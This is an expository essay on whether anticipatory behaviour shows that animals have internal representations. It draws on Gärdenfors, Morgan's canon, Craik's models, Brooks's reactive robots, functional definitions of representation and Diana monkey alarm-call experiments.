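# Anticipatory behaviour as a criterion for internal representation in animals

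## What it means to act on something that is not there

Anticipatory behaviour is behaviour suited to a state of affairs that has not yet come about, whatever mechanism produces it. Examples include a squirrel storing nuts in autumn and a cat settling down outside a mouse-hole. Many philosophers and psychologists treat such behaviour as the mark of an internal representation, a state inside the animal that stands for something else and guides what the animal does about it. The squirrel cannot perceive the coming winter, so it seems that something inside it must guide its behaviour in place of a stimulus. Critics reply that instinct, habit or bodily condition can produce well-timed behaviour without any representation.

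Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, observe that comparative psychologists, who study the mental capacities of different species, typically take "cognition" to mean the use of internal representations that can stand in for absent stimuli. Yet these psychologists hardly agree on what an animal would have to do to show that it has such representations.

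### A leopard behind a bush

Suppose a small antelope sees a leopard slip behind a bush. The leopard makes no sound, and the wind carries its scent away from the antelope. For the next ten minutes the antelope goes on grazing but keeps well clear of the bush.

Suppose an antelope avoids a bush after seeing a leopard. One explanation is that the sight of the leopard alarmed it, and that until the alarm subsides it shies away from anything dense and dark. On this explanation, nothing in the antelope stands for the leopard. If alarm of this kind explains everything the antelope does, the antelope is a reactive organism, meaning that present stimulation and bodily condition account for its behaviour without internal stand-ins for absent things. A reactive organism can still retain effects of past events, such as this alarm.

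The other explanation is that the antelope retains a state that stands in for a leopard at that place. Such a state has content, which is whatever must be true for the state to be correct (or, if the state directs an action, whatever must happen for it to be fulfilled). Here the content is roughly that there is a leopard behind that bush. If the leopard has since left, the state is incorrect, but the antelope still makes its detour. This is misrepresentation, in which a representation is wrong about its target but still guides behaviour. On the first explanation, the antelope has only lingering alarm, which can be excessive or useless but cannot be wrong about anything.

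Both accounts predict the detour, so the detour cannot distinguish between them, but other behaviour might. The antelope might later come back from the far side, where the bush looks quite different. If its alarm was attached to the look of the bush, the bush should now cause little alarm. If the alarm was attached to nothing in particular, the antelope should be about equally jumpy everywhere. If the antelope has a stand-in for a leopard *at a place*, it should avoid that place whatever route it takes.

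An antelope that keeps to open ground after a leopard disappears behind a bush, but makes for cover after an eagle does, has retained something about which predator it saw. However, this result would rule out only a single, general fear response. Barton and Barrett mention monkeys that respond to the alarm call for each kind of predator with the escape that suits it, and two kinds of alarm, each tied to its own escape, might be enough to explain that.

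The clearest test between the two accounts comes when the antelope sees the leopard two hundred metres off, walking away. The alarm account treats this as a fresh fright and predicts that the antelope will avoid the bush at least as much as before. The stand-in account predicts that the antelope will immediately stop avoiding the bush but stay on guard against the leopard where it now is. A defender of the alarm account could add a mechanism that switches off the fear of one place when the predator turns up at another. But every such addition makes the alarm function more like the stand-in, and after enough of them the two accounts may differ only in name.

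*Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (Gärdenfors, 1995) contrasts how snakes and cats hunt mice. A snake strikes at a mouse by sight or by sensing its heat. The bitten mouse usually runs some distance before it dies, and the snake tracks it by smell alone. Even if the mouse dies in front of it, the snake follows the scent trail to the body, then finds the head, where swallowing starts, by touch. The snake uses these senses in sequence, and they share no information. A cat combines information from its eyes, ears, nose and paws. It expects a mouse that vanishes at one side of a curtain to appear at the other, and it waits at a mouse hole. Gärdenfors concludes that the cat has a central representation of a mouse and that the snake, as far as one can tell, has none.

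The snake shows why "out of sight" is too loose a description of absence. Its tracking is online throughout, meaning that present input from the target, in this case scent, drives it. A process is offline when it runs without such input. The cat at the hole looks like an offline case, but a mouse-hole may well smell of mouse, and an experimenter would want to check for that.

### Hidden now, or still to come

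The leopard hidden from the antelope differs from the winter ahead of the squirrel, although writers on anticipation often group them together because neither is available to the senses. The leopard exists now, behind the bush, and has already affected the antelope by being seen, so it could have left a trace that persists. Next winter does not exist yet and has affected nothing. An animal can be in touch with it only through some regularity that links present or past events to later ones. The animal may have learned that regularity, or natural selection may have built it into the animal's ancestors. The two cases also differ in when the animal can turn out to be wrong. The antelope can already be wrong about whether a leopard is behind the bush, while an expectation about winter can turn out wrong only later.

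Many cases mix the two. The cat infers that a mouse is there now and expects it to come out later. Avoiding the bush is anticipatory insofar as it prevents an attack, but the attack is likely only because the leopard is already there.

Gärdenfors makes a similar distinction. A cued representation stands for something present, or at least is triggered by something in a recent situation, so the antelope's representation of the leopard would count as cued. A detached representation needs no such trigger. His example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips its leaves and returns to fish for termites with it. He allows for degrees of detachment, which seems right because "recent" has no precise cutoff.

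### Evidence, necessity and definition

It is easy to confuse the claims that anticipation is *evidence* for representation, that it is *necessary* for representation, and that it *defines* representation. Doctors take fever as evidence of infection, although some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes, and nobody thinks that an infection is just a high temperature. Similarly, a criterion for representation is evidence that justifies attributing one, whereas a definition states what a representation is.

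The strength of the evidence depends on the rival explanation. A behaviour favours representation over an alternative to the extent that it is more probable if there is a representation than if the alternative is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the antelope's detour has a probability of 0.9 on either account. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the detour does not favour either account, even though it fits the idea of a stand-in. If grazing calmly by the bush after seeing the leopard leave has a probability of 0.8 with a stand-in and 0.1 with alarm alone, the ratio is 8, and the behaviour is useful evidence for a stand-in. Barton and Barrett similarly argue that results that are only *consistent* with representation cannot rule out plausible alternatives. They judge the results of well-known memory experiments on scrub jays and rats to be of this kind.

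A squirrel's gathering suits the coming winter very well, but according to Gärdenfors the squirrel has no representation of winter and is not planning at all. Even if someone fills its stores, it goes on gathering until the urge has passed. Behaviour that suits a future event can therefore be weak evidence that the animal represents that event. As with the departing leopard, the informative observation is what the animal does when circumstances change.

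Gärdenfors's own account of representation suggests that a creature could have representations without ever anticipating anything, which would mean that anticipation is not necessary for representation. He calls anything that adds information to sensory input a representation, and notes that adding information makes mistakes possible. A bird that sees an object in full view *as food* has added the information that the object can be swallowed. Someone who thinks anticipation is necessary might reply that seeing a thing as food already involves expecting to be able to eat it. That reply saves the claim, but only by counting a large part of ordinary perception as anticipation.

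The converse question is whether anticipation requires representation, and even defenders of representation have been careful here. Clark and Toribio, in *Doing without representing?*, called tasks about absent things "representation-hungry". Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, points out that Clark and Toribio claimed only a prima facie need for representations in such tasks and left room for an unexpected explanation without them.

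The strongest claim would be a definition, on which being a representation simply consists in producing anticipatory behaviour. Neither could then occur without the other, so a single clear counterexample in either direction would refute the definition. If Gärdenfors is right, the squirrel is already one. Philosophers who define representation by its function have accordingly required more than well-timed behaviour. A definition can just as easily require too little. Gärdenfors cites the psychologist Roitblat's characterisation of representations as whatever allows past experience to affect later behaviour, and rejects it as too liberal. It would count the antelope's lingering alarm as a representation.

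Another doubt is whether absent things deserve special attention at all. Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, argue that whether thinking about the absent needs representations depends on whether more basic forms of cognition need them. If so, the hidden leopard cannot settle the matter by itself, because the answer depends on what was happening while the leopard was in plain view. They may be right about what representations are and where they occur, but the hidden leopard still has a practical advantage. While the leopard is in view, an observer can hardly separate its effects from those of a stand-in for it, and hiding the leopard removes its direct effects.

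### Morgan's canon

When two explanations fit the same behaviour, comparative psychologists often turn to a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan laid down in 1894. It forbids interpreting an action as the outcome of a higher psychical faculty if it can be interpreted as the outcome of a lower one. *Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 2019) sets the original beside a 1903 rewording, in which Morgan required that the lower interpretation be a *fair* one and explained that "lower" refers to the scale of psychological evolution and development. Morgan criticised people who credited a dog that opened a latched gate with reasoning about the latch, when it might have learned the trick by trial and error.

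The canon puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the antelope has an internal representation. Alarm ranks below representation, so a sceptic needs only a workable explanation based on alarm, and one is nearly always available. Anyone who argues for representation has to find behaviour that alarm cannot reasonably explain.

This burden is heavier on some readings of the rule than on others. Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* distinguishes several versions that the literature tends to confuse. Under what he calls the Conservative Canon, researchers should *adopt* the least sophisticated explanation that fits the data, and so conclude that the antelope is merely alarmed. Under the Restraining Canon, they should only refrain from accepting the stand-in while the alarm account remains viable, and need not accept the alarm account either. Morgan wavered between the two.

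Fitzpatrick rejects both, and his case against the Conservative Canon is hard to answer. If the data do not favour either of two explanations, a rule that selects one goes beyond the data. One can stay neutral instead. The rule is usually defended on the grounds that people over-attribute clever processes to animals, but under-attribution is also an error, and the rule makes it more likely. He would replace the canon with Evidentialism, the principle that we should choose between explanations on the evidence. For the antelope's detour, this gives the same advice as the Restraining Canon, which is to suspend judgement. The two principles differ once the only version of the alarm account that still fits the data is a strained one. A strict reading of the Restraining Canon would still forbid the stand-in then, though Morgan's own word "fairly" suggests that he would not have been so strict.

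Textbooks regularly misrepresent Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations. Thomas reviewed 32 textbooks on the history of psychology published between 1991 and 2005 and found that 18 made this mistake, while only three gave a generally accurate account. Morgan had written that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of truth". The distinction between lower and simpler matters here because a lower explanation can be the more complicated one. An alarm with separate provisions for direction, kind of predator and departures is more elaborate than a single retained state about where the leopard is. Fitzpatrick similarly argues that explaining behaviour by associative learning may require more assumptions about an animal's past experience than crediting the animal with a more sophisticated capacity.

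### From Craik's model to Brooks's robots

Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, gave the idea of an inner stand-in its classic mechanical form. It was the only work that Craik published before his death in 1945. He starts from prediction. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will bear a train can build it and see, or can translate the bridge into numbers, calculate, and translate the result back into a claim about the bridge. Craik noticed that some machines go through the same three steps. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds up oscillations of different frequencies so that the sum rises and falls as the water does at a given port. In modern notation it computes

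h(t) = A₁cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

where h(t) is the height of the tide at time t and each term has its own size, frequency and starting point. Since nobody has to wait for the sea, the machine can run ahead of it.

Craik defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a relation-structure similar to that of the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. His hypothesis was that nervous systems contain such models. The senses turn outer events into neural patterns, the patterns interact, and the result excites the muscles. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. Craik held that animals do this too, on a more restricted scale, representing danger before it comes and so avoiding it without having to learn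 from repeated injury.

Craik offered this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence scanty. His machines show that a model is enough for prediction, but not that every creature that copes with the future has one. Similar structure is also common, and isn't enough for representation. Craik himself remarks that the emptying of a pool parallels the discharge of a cat's electrified fur, but neither represents the other unless an organism uses one to deal with the other. He also saw that any model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates, which leaves room for misrepresentation.

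Nearly half a century later, in *Intelligence Without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) explored how far a machine could get without such a model. His mobile robots ran unsupervised in ordinary offices and had no central store of information about the world. They used many simple units that each produced an activity, worked in parallel and connected directly to the world through sensing and acting. Jordanous (2020) describes the design as independent layers of reactive behaviour, guided by the evolution of natural intelligence.

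Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply in the same journal volume, explains how such a creature manages. An artificial insect that feeds on sugar among slow predators might have one unit that makes it wander, another that makes it feed when sugar is nearby, and a third that makes it run when a predator comes too close. A fourth unit makes it stop short when a shape looms, overriding the others. The insect seems to an onlooker to choose among goals, but it never predicts the results of its actions. It does not need to, as long as the right cues keep appearing at the right time.

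Kirsh thinks a creature driven by perception can anticipate the future only if there is evidence of the future in its present. Brooks's units have internal states, so they might cope when what comes next is a simple function of what they sense now. But when the same cues can precede different futures that require opposite actions, Kirsh thinks the creature needs memory and some way of weighing its options. He is mainly concerned with concepts, which an agent can combine and apply to new cases. An animal might represent a leopard behind a bush without having concepts in that demanding sense.

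Kirsh also doubts that the robots are free of representations. Their wires carry signals that vary with edges and other features of the surroundings. He points out that if varying with a thing were enough to represent it, Brooks would have been building representations all along.

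## How philosophers define representation by its function

Kirsh's remark about the robots' wires points to a general problem. Inner states that vary with the surroundings are common in thermostats and immune systems as well as in brains, so anyone who calls such a state a representation ought to say what else it does. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, calls this the job description challenge. To meet it, one must say what a physical state has to do inside a system to function as a representation.

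Ramsey compares representations with pumps. Suppose a biologist says that an organ contains a pump and, when colleagues ask how it works, answers that it absorbs a certain chemical. The colleagues would reply that this is a sponge, since a pump has to move material from one place to another. Similarly, a scientist who calls a brain state a representation but describes it only as passing a signal along has described a relay.

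The challenge is to explain what makes something function as a representation, which is a different question from what gives it its content. A compass needle functions as a representation because someone consults it to learn about directions, but that doesn't explain why its position concerns north rather than something else. Maps, road signs and thermometers also get their function from the people who use them. Driftwood that happens to lie in the pattern of a map represents nothing until someone navigates by it. The challenge is hard because an antelope's brain contains no such user, and if it did, that user would need a mind of its own, which would need explaining in turn. The answer therefore has to describe the use of a representation in mechanical terms.

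Ramsey thinks that much of neuroscience fails the challenge because it treats detectors as representations. A detector is a state that something in the environment reliably triggers, such as a brain cell firing when an edge at a certain angle comes into view. The immune system also reacts reliably to infections, yet nobody would say that its job is to represent them. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) describes Ramsey's fear that if detectors qualify, the claim that cognition uses representations shrinks to the "remarkably boring thesis" that cognition involves states triggered by specific conditions. Ward draws two constraints from Ramsey's discussion. An answer should fit what people ordinarily recognise as representations, such as maps and memories. It should also avoid counting every relay as a representation, while still including states that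 scientists usefully describe as representations.

### Standing in for what is absent

Philosophers largely agree that representations stand in for something else, but they disagree about what standing in involves. Ward finds near consensus on the first point, and Martínez (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation*, likewise describes representations as entities inside a system that stand for other entities, often outside it.

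John Haugeland's influential definition of representation in *Representational Genera* (1991) has three conditions. First, the system must need to coordinate its behaviour with features of the world that are not always "reliably present and manifest" to it. Second, it must do this by having something else stand in for those features and guide its behaviour. Third, the stand-in must belong to a general scheme in which many possible stand-ins correspond in a regular way to many possible states of affairs.

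A retained state that keeps the antelope away from the leopard's bush would meet the first two conditions. The scheme condition also requires the same machinery to be able to register a leopard behind a different bush, or an eagle overhead, by going into a correspondingly different state. An inner switch that could only mean "leopard behind that bush" would be too ad hoc to meet this condition.

Critics have charged that this last demand is circular. Haugeland calls the scheme a *representational* one, so a reader must already know what representing is in order to apply the definition. The critics are right about the wording, but it can be changed. One could describe the scheme as a family of states that vary systematically with the things they stand in for and are used by the same machinery. The dances of honeybees form such a family, since a different dance sends the bees to a different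 place. With this change, however, the demand establishes only that representations come in families, and the definition has to rely on the demands of absence and guidance to explain what a representation is.

In *Coordinating with the Future*, Pezzulo (2008) grounds representation in an agent's ability to predict. He holds that real mental activity begins when an organism can produce a representation endogenously, rather than as a consequence of what it currently perceives, and use it to select and guide its conduct towards a goal. A system without this ability may be well adapted, but in his view it has no true cognitive mind. This requirement is stricter than Haugeland's and close to what Gärdenfors calls a detached representation. The antelope's state might satisfy Haugeland but not Pezzulo, because the sight of a leopard triggered it.

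In a 2014 book on vision, Nico Orlandi also defines representations as states that guide performance and can occur in the absence of what they represent. Orlandi later titled an essay *Representing as Coordinating with Absence* (2020). Mole and Zhao (2015), in *Vision and abstraction*, identify two criteria in the book. What the state is about must be absent, meaning that it affects the senses only partially or not at all. It must also be distal, meaning that it belongs to the object and stays constant while the light, the angle and the image on the retina change. Orlandi concludes that the visual system uses no representations in producing what we see, although what we see may itself be a representation.

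Orlandi wants such claims to be open to experiment, and Mole and Zhao respond with a study that Zhao ran with other colleagues. In it, 56 students each watched 400 arrays of coloured discs. For half of the students, certain colours always came in fixed pairs, such as a red disc with a blue one immediately to its right, though the pair could appear anywhere on the grid. The students showed no awareness of the rule. After a rest of about two minutes, they saw a single disc for a tenth of a second, waited three seconds, and pointed to where it had been. Students who had seen the pairs placed a red disc slightly further to the right than the others did, towards where its blue partner would have been. Mole and Zhao argue that these students had retained information about something both absent and distal, because no blue disc was on the screen and the pairing had held wherever the images fell on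 the retina. They conclude that the students' visual systems used representations by Orlandi's own criteria.

The shift was small, and a learned association between red and "something to the right" might be enough to produce it. If so, the experiment counts against Orlandi's view of vision only because the criteria allow associations to qualify as representations. Comparative psychologists usually treat association as the alternative to representation.

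### A car with a map inside it

In *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, Gładziejewski (2015) includes absence among several requirements for representation. He counts a mechanism as representational if it meets conditions of structural resemblance, action guidance, decouplability and error detection. He explains them with an imaginary car, borrowed from Ramsey and the philosopher Robert Cummins, that has to steer itself through an S-shaped track. The car contains a groove of the same shape. As the car moves forward, a rudder slides along the groove and turns the steering wheel, so the car gets through without touching the walls.

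Structural resemblance means that the parts of the representation are related to one another as the parts of its object are. More exactly, one can pair at least some parts v₁, v₂, … of the representation one-to-one with parts o₁, o₂, … of the object, and some relations among the former with relations among the latter, so that whenever a relation holds between v₁ and v₂, the paired relation holds between o₁ and o₂. For example, if a left bend comes before a right bend in the groove, a left bend comes before a right bend in the track. This is close to Craik's idea of a shared relation-structure. Gładziejewski, like Craik, recognises that such resemblances are common, so he also requires that the mechanism's success depend on the resemblance, as it does in this example, where the car crashes if the groove or the track is reshaped.

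The groove guides action through the steering wheel, which is what Gładziejewski calls a consumer, a part of the mechanism that uses the representation. To do its job, the wheel has to turn as the track turns, but it has no contact with the track and takes its direction from the groove. This answers Ramsey's worry about the missing reader, since a steering wheel can use a groove without understanding it.

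Resemblance and guidance are not enough for representation. A key opens a door only if its shape matches the lock, but nobody thinks that a key represents a lock. To exclude such cases, Gładziejewski adds decouplability, which can be weak or strong. A representation is weakly decouplable if it can guide action while neither it nor its consumer has any causal connection with the object. The groove passes this test, but the key fails because it works only by touching the lock. A representation is strongly decouplable if it can guide action while the *whole system* is out of contact with the object. The car would need something more elaborate for this, such as a miniature car and miniature tracks on which it could try out different grooves before setting off. Strong decouplability need not involve planning, however. A state that steers the antelope round the bush would qualify, because the antelope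 now has no contact with the hidden leopard if we set aside the original sighting.

The car detects error if it can register that its map has failed to guide it correctly. Sensors on its sides might count bumps against the wall and, after a certain number, stop the car so that it can choose another groove. Alternatively, the car could record the sensor readings that its miniature produced on the model track, compare them with the readings from the real track, and stop when the two differ too much.

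Gładziejewski thinks that the concept of representation has typical cases rather than sharp borders, and says that he is not defining it. In his view, any state that meets all four of his conditions is enough like a typical case, such as a map, to count as a representation. A state that fails one of them might still be a representation. Yet he also writes that nothing is truly representational unless it can work offline, which makes decouplability sound necessary. If it is necessary, finding that an animal's state never runs offline would rule out a representation; if it isn't, the finding would leave the question open.

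### Anticipation as the source of error

The error condition comes from Mark Bickhard, whose theory of representation begins with action. Bickhard argues that an animal cannot directly check whether a representation matches the world, because it has no view of the world independent of its own representations. It can, however, notice that an action has failed. A cat that pounces into long grass presupposes that there is something there to catch, and for Bickhard such presuppositions supply the representation's content. If nothing is there, the presupposition is false, and the cat can discover this when it catches nothing.

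Miłkowski (2015), in *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, applies the idea to anticipation. The mechanisms he describes use a model to predict their later input, compare the prediction with the input that arrives, and typically use any mismatch to correct the model. Because the prediction's function is to be checked, it can turn out true or false for the system itself. A trace of past stimulation predicts nothing, so it can't be true or false in this way. Miłkowski excludes cases in which one system runs ahead of another only because the two are coupled, since nothing in them corrects errors.

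Miłkowski also excludes some simpler devices. A mousetrap that closes on a finger has gone wrong from its owner's point of view, but nothing in the trap distinguishes a finger from a mouse. The Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, is a harder case. Two heavy balls spin with the engine. When it runs too fast, they swing outwards and close the steam valve, and when it slows, they drop and open it. This is feedback, but Miłkowski does not count it as error detection, because the governor responds only to its new input and never evaluates its earlier output.

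One might object that an animal can be wrong without being able to find out, just as an old map can be wrong about a coastline nobody ever sails to. Bielecka and Miłkowski's *Representationalism and Rationality* quotes a passage in which Jerry Fodor contrasts Macbeth, who sometimes mistakes an appearance for a dagger but can recover from the mistake, with a frog that snaps at pellets and cannot tell them from flies. For Fodor, the frog makes mistakes too. Under Bickhard's requirement, the frog would not represent what it snaps at unless it had some way to register the failure. That requirement seems very demanding if we only want to allow for error, but less so if we want to know what difference error makes to the animal.

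Bielecka and Miłkowski give an argument for taking error seriously that applies to animals without language. A dog digs for a bone in the garden, unaware that its owner has removed it. A rational agent that represents its situation well enough chooses means that are likely to succeed, but digging here will fail. So either the dog is irrational or it misrepresents where the bone is, and the second explanation is plainly better. The argument is valid, but it assumes that the dog is rational in the relevant sense. Someone who thinks the smell of the flowerbed simply triggers digging would not accept that assumption, and the digging alone cannot show which view is correct.

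Another objection is that a mismatch is only a difference between two signals, which a brain can compare without either one meaning anything, just as a computer can compare two strings of digits. Miłkowski accepts much of this. He says that a robot that scans its data for corrupted digits detects errors but does not represent anything by doing so. For him, the comparison must be part of a larger process whose explanation mentions a target in the world. This excludes the robot, but it also means that error detection alone cannot define representation, because the definition must also explain what gives the process a target.

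### Senses of decoupling

Most of these accounts rely on decoupling, a term used in several senses. *Representation and "reliable presence"*, an essay that prefers definitions based on biological function, presents this ambiguity as one of its main objections to them. Ward classifies the senses by what is decoupled from what.

A *state* can be independent of a *stimulus*. Someone can think of a bagel when there is none in the room, and can recognise one in poor light or half hidden by a napkin. This kind of independence matters most for the case of the hidden leopard. An animal's internal state could occur across many different views of an object without also occurring when the object is absent.

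Ward associates the philosopher Kim Sterelny with a sense of decoupling in which the *stimulus* does not fix the *action*. An antelope that hears an alarm call might run if it is alone and freeze if it has a calf beside it. Sterelny calls this response breadth. He reserves the term "decoupled representation" for states that track some aspect of the world without having the function of controlling any particular behaviour. A belief about where water is, for example, can serve for drinking, bathing or ambushing prey. Ward points out that flexible responses might show that an animal has representations without showing which of its states are the representations. They may not even show that it has any. An antelope that eats grass when hungry and ignores it when full responds in two ways to one stimulus, and its bodily condition explains the difference.

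In Rick Grush's theory of emulators, decoupling means that a controller is disconnected from the real environment. When a diver rehearses a somersault in her head, she sends something like the usual commands to an inner model of her body, which Grush calls an emulator, instead of to her muscles.

Ward's own proposal concerns states whose content is about what to do. According to Ward, a state that directs action is a representation, rather than a mere trigger, if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. The firing of a motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract, but it does not represent the command "contract". In contrast, the same state of a monkey's premotor cortex, a region involved in preparing movements, can lead the monkey to grasp a fruit through different movements of the arm and fingers, depending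 on the fruit's shape and the position of the hand.

Ward calls a state "specific" if, roughly, fine changes in the state would make fine changes in the outcome. This excludes the brain activity that keeps a person upright while throwing a ball, since that activity supports every other action as well. The word "can" means that the state must be able to decouple, though it may never do so. A state that has always produced grasping in the same way still qualifies if it would have produced it differently when there was an obstacle or an injured finger.

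By her condition, the squirrel's urge to gather may represent storing nuts as something to be done, even if nothing in the squirrel represents winter, provided the urge can get nuts into the ground by whatever climbing, carrying and digging the situation demands. The absence of an outcome does little to show that a state represents it as a goal, because a trigger's effect has usually not happened yet either.

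Ward admits that it is unclear how to count behaviours. If beating at 80 and at 90 beats a minute count as two behaviours, then the heart has two ways of circulating blood and might count as a representation after all. She suggests that which differences matter might depend on the purposes of the explanation or on the part of the system that uses the state, but she does not develop either suggestion fully. She notes that definitions based on stimuli have the same problem, because an object seen from a millimetre further away could count as a new stimulus.

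### Definitions that do not require absence

On Tyler Burge's account of perception, an animal can represent an object that is still in view. Burge defines perceptual constancies as capacities to represent something as the same despite significant variations in sensory stimulation. For example, as a leopard walks away from an antelope, the leopard's image on the antelope's retina shrinks, but an antelope with size constancy continues to see an animal of the same size. For Burge, these constancies distinguish perception, which concerns things in the world, from mere sensory registration, which reflects only the state of the sense organs.

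Burge warns that constancy cannot serve as an independent criterion for representation, because its definition already contains the word "represent". Miłkowski adds that different mechanisms can produce a constancy. Some may integrate several sources of information and check for errors, while others may only track how fast the stimulus is changing. Experimenters can still look for constancy, however. If an animal's response tracks an object's real size across many different retinal sizes, a simple detector for retinal size cannot explain the response.

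Teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain content by biological or learned function, also leaves absence out of the definition. In Fred Dretske's version, a state N indicates a condition F when F is certain given N (P(F | N) = 1), so indication can never be wrong. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, uses a farming example to explain how Dretske's theory still allows for error. Suppose a unit in a farmhand's brain fires at cows and sometimes at horses, so it strictly indicates only "cow or horse". When it fires, the farmhand fetches a milking stool. Fetching the stool is useful only with cows, so cows are the reason that learning connects the unit to this action. The unit thereby acquires the function of indicating cows, and when a horse later sets it off, it misrepresents the horse as a cow.

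Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that this theory faces a dilemma. If indication during learning has to be perfect, the theory allows no mistakes while an animal is learning, although animals clearly make them. If a looser correlation is enough, too many things could count as the content. For example, a bird might peck at a hundred small, dark, moving specks, of which ninety are flies. The unit that controls its pecking would correlate perfectly with specks and less well with flies, even though only the flies fed it.

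Other teleosemanticists choose between such candidates in different ways. Ruth Millikan asks what had to be true in the past for the mechanism that uses the signal to serve its purpose, which favours food. Karen Neander asks what the sensory system has the function of responding to, which favours something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Shea allows functions to arise from evolution, from learning or from what keeps an individual going, and asks which relations between inner states and the world explain how the system performs them. Buckner looks instead to future learning, and holds that a representation is about whatever it tends to track better as the animal learns from failed predictions. If those failures gradually make a bird better at telling flies from dirt, it was representing flies. This gives anticipation a part in fixing content, but it doesn't require the fly to be out of sight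 at any point.

Rupert defends the detectors that Ramsey dismissed. He argues that a detector is a mental representation when it belongs to an architecture that explains intelligent behaviour, helps to direct behaviour at the thing it responds to, and does so through distinctively cognitive processes such as learning from error. Cells that respond to edges, for example, do not trigger any one response, but help us to see tables, which we can then use in different ways, such as putting a cup on one or pushing it against the door to keep out intruders.

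Rupert also thinks that Ramsey's argument proves too much. Ramsey argues that detection cannot amount to representation because it occurs all over nature. Rupert replies that electrostatic forces do too, yet biologists still appeal to them to explain how cells copy DNA, so something common can still have a special role within a particular system. He reports Ramsey's rejoinder that detectors play the same role, passing on a cause, wherever they occur. Rupert has a good answer for the edge cells, whose contribution does seem to depend on how the rest of the system uses them. His conditions are harder to apply to a simple animal, because they are only as clear as the distinction between cognitive and other processes.

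### Present things and false alarms

The antelope's perception can be wrong even when the leopard seems to be in full view, for instance if the "leopard" is a spotted log. Nanay (2019), in *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, treats this possibility of error as what matters for representation. He says that light-sensitive cells in the retina carry information about a scene but cannot misrepresent it, whereas states of the primary visual cortex can. If he is right, seeing a leopard involves representation even when the leopard is there, and a definition that required the represented thing to be absent would exclude one of the most familiar kinds of representation.

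Defenders of the absence condition usually answer that the state only has to be *capable* of occurring offline. An antelope's perception of a leopard would then qualify if the same state could persist when the leopard hid. This is a sensible reply, but it makes whether the antelope's current perception is a representation depend on what its brain could do later. Suppose two animals see leopards equally well, with the same constancies and the same mistakes, but only one can keep the state going for a few seconds after the leopard disappears. On this reply, only that animal represents the leopard in front of it. Burge would say that both do, and it is hard to see what the other animal's vision lacks. Under Orlandi's wording, something that only partially affects the senses also counts as absent, so a visible leopard could qualify because its far side is always hidden. But then nearly everything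 we see would qualify, and the condition would exclude very little.

False alarms create the opposite problem, because any detector that misfires enters a state whose target is absent. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) traces both offline thought and error to the causal decoupling of a state from the thing it represents, and gives the example of a piece of rope that triggers someone's representation of a snake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector fires at 90 per cent of snakes and 5 per cent of sticks, and that an animal passes one snake and fifty sticks a day. On average the detector fires 0.9 times a day at snakes and 2.5 times at sticks, so almost three quarters of its firings happen with no snake present. If occurring without the target were enough to make a state a representation, this detector's state would qualify, and a less accurate detector would meet the criterion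 more often.

The absence of the thing represented is therefore not a sufficient criterion. Pezzulo's requirement that the state arise from within excludes a snake detector's response to a rope, because the rope is a present stimulus, but it does not exclude a cell that fires at random. Haugeland and Gładziejewski require the state to guide behaviour in the absent thing's place. This is more promising, because a random firing would seldom lead an animal to do what suits a particular snake in a particular spot. A detector's mistake about a rope also depends on the rope, so if the rope is covered, the detector should stop firing, apart from any lingering alarm. An animal that has a stand-in for a snake should keep avoiding the spot where the snake disappeared, and if it saw which way the snake was heading, it should be wary of the place where the snake is likely to come out.

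## Predators and prey that have gone out of sight

Wild predators are hard to control in experiments, so researchers have instead played recordings of predators to monkeys, pulled sticks up trees in front of birds, moved the shelters of frightened mice and emptied the boxes in which spiders had seen prey. The animals in these experiments all behave as if something absent mattered to them. But in each experiment the animal can still perceive or follow something, and a sceptic can try to explain the behaviour by that alone.

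### Diana monkeys and an eagle they have not seen

Diana monkeys live in the forests of West Africa, where leopards and crowned eagles hunt them, and the males have a different alarm call for each predator. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler showed in 1980 that wild vervet monkeys respond suitably to recorded alarm calls for different predators, as Suzuki recounts in *Animal linguistics*. But each call may simply trigger its own reaction in the listener's nervous system, much as the scrape of nails on a chalkboard makes people cringe, a comparison made in the magazine Sapiens.

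Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999), in *Conceptual semantics in a nonhuman primate*, used habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated event, to study the question. They played wild Diana monkeys two sounds separated by five minutes of silence and observed their response to the second. The second sound was the voice of one of two predators. The first was the same voice, a male monkey's alarm call for that predator, or a male's alarm call for the other predator. When the second sound is an eagle's shriek, the predictions are as follows.

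| First sound | Second sound | New alarm calls if monkeys track the sound | New alarm calls if monkeys track the predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle's shriek | Eagle's shriek | Few | Few |
| Male's eagle alarm | Eagle's shriek | Many | Few |
| Male's leopard alarm | Eagle's shriek | Many | Many |

The monkeys behaved as predicted in the last column. An eagle's shriek provoked little new calling if they had already heard a monkey's eagle alarm, even though the two sounds are nothing alike, but it set them calling again if they had heard a leopard alarm.

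The middle row matters most because it is the only one where the two predictions differ. If the monkeys had merely grown used to a sound, a new sound should have revived their calling. The last row tests whether any alarm leaves monkeys too tired or too wary to call much for the next few minutes. If so, they should have been just as quiet after the leopard alarm.

The eagle is absent here, since the monkeys have neither seen nor heard it when the shriek begins. The shriek is present, so their response to it is online. The evidence for a stand-in is that the alarm call had an effect on the monkeys that lasted through five minutes of silence and changed how they responded to the shriek.

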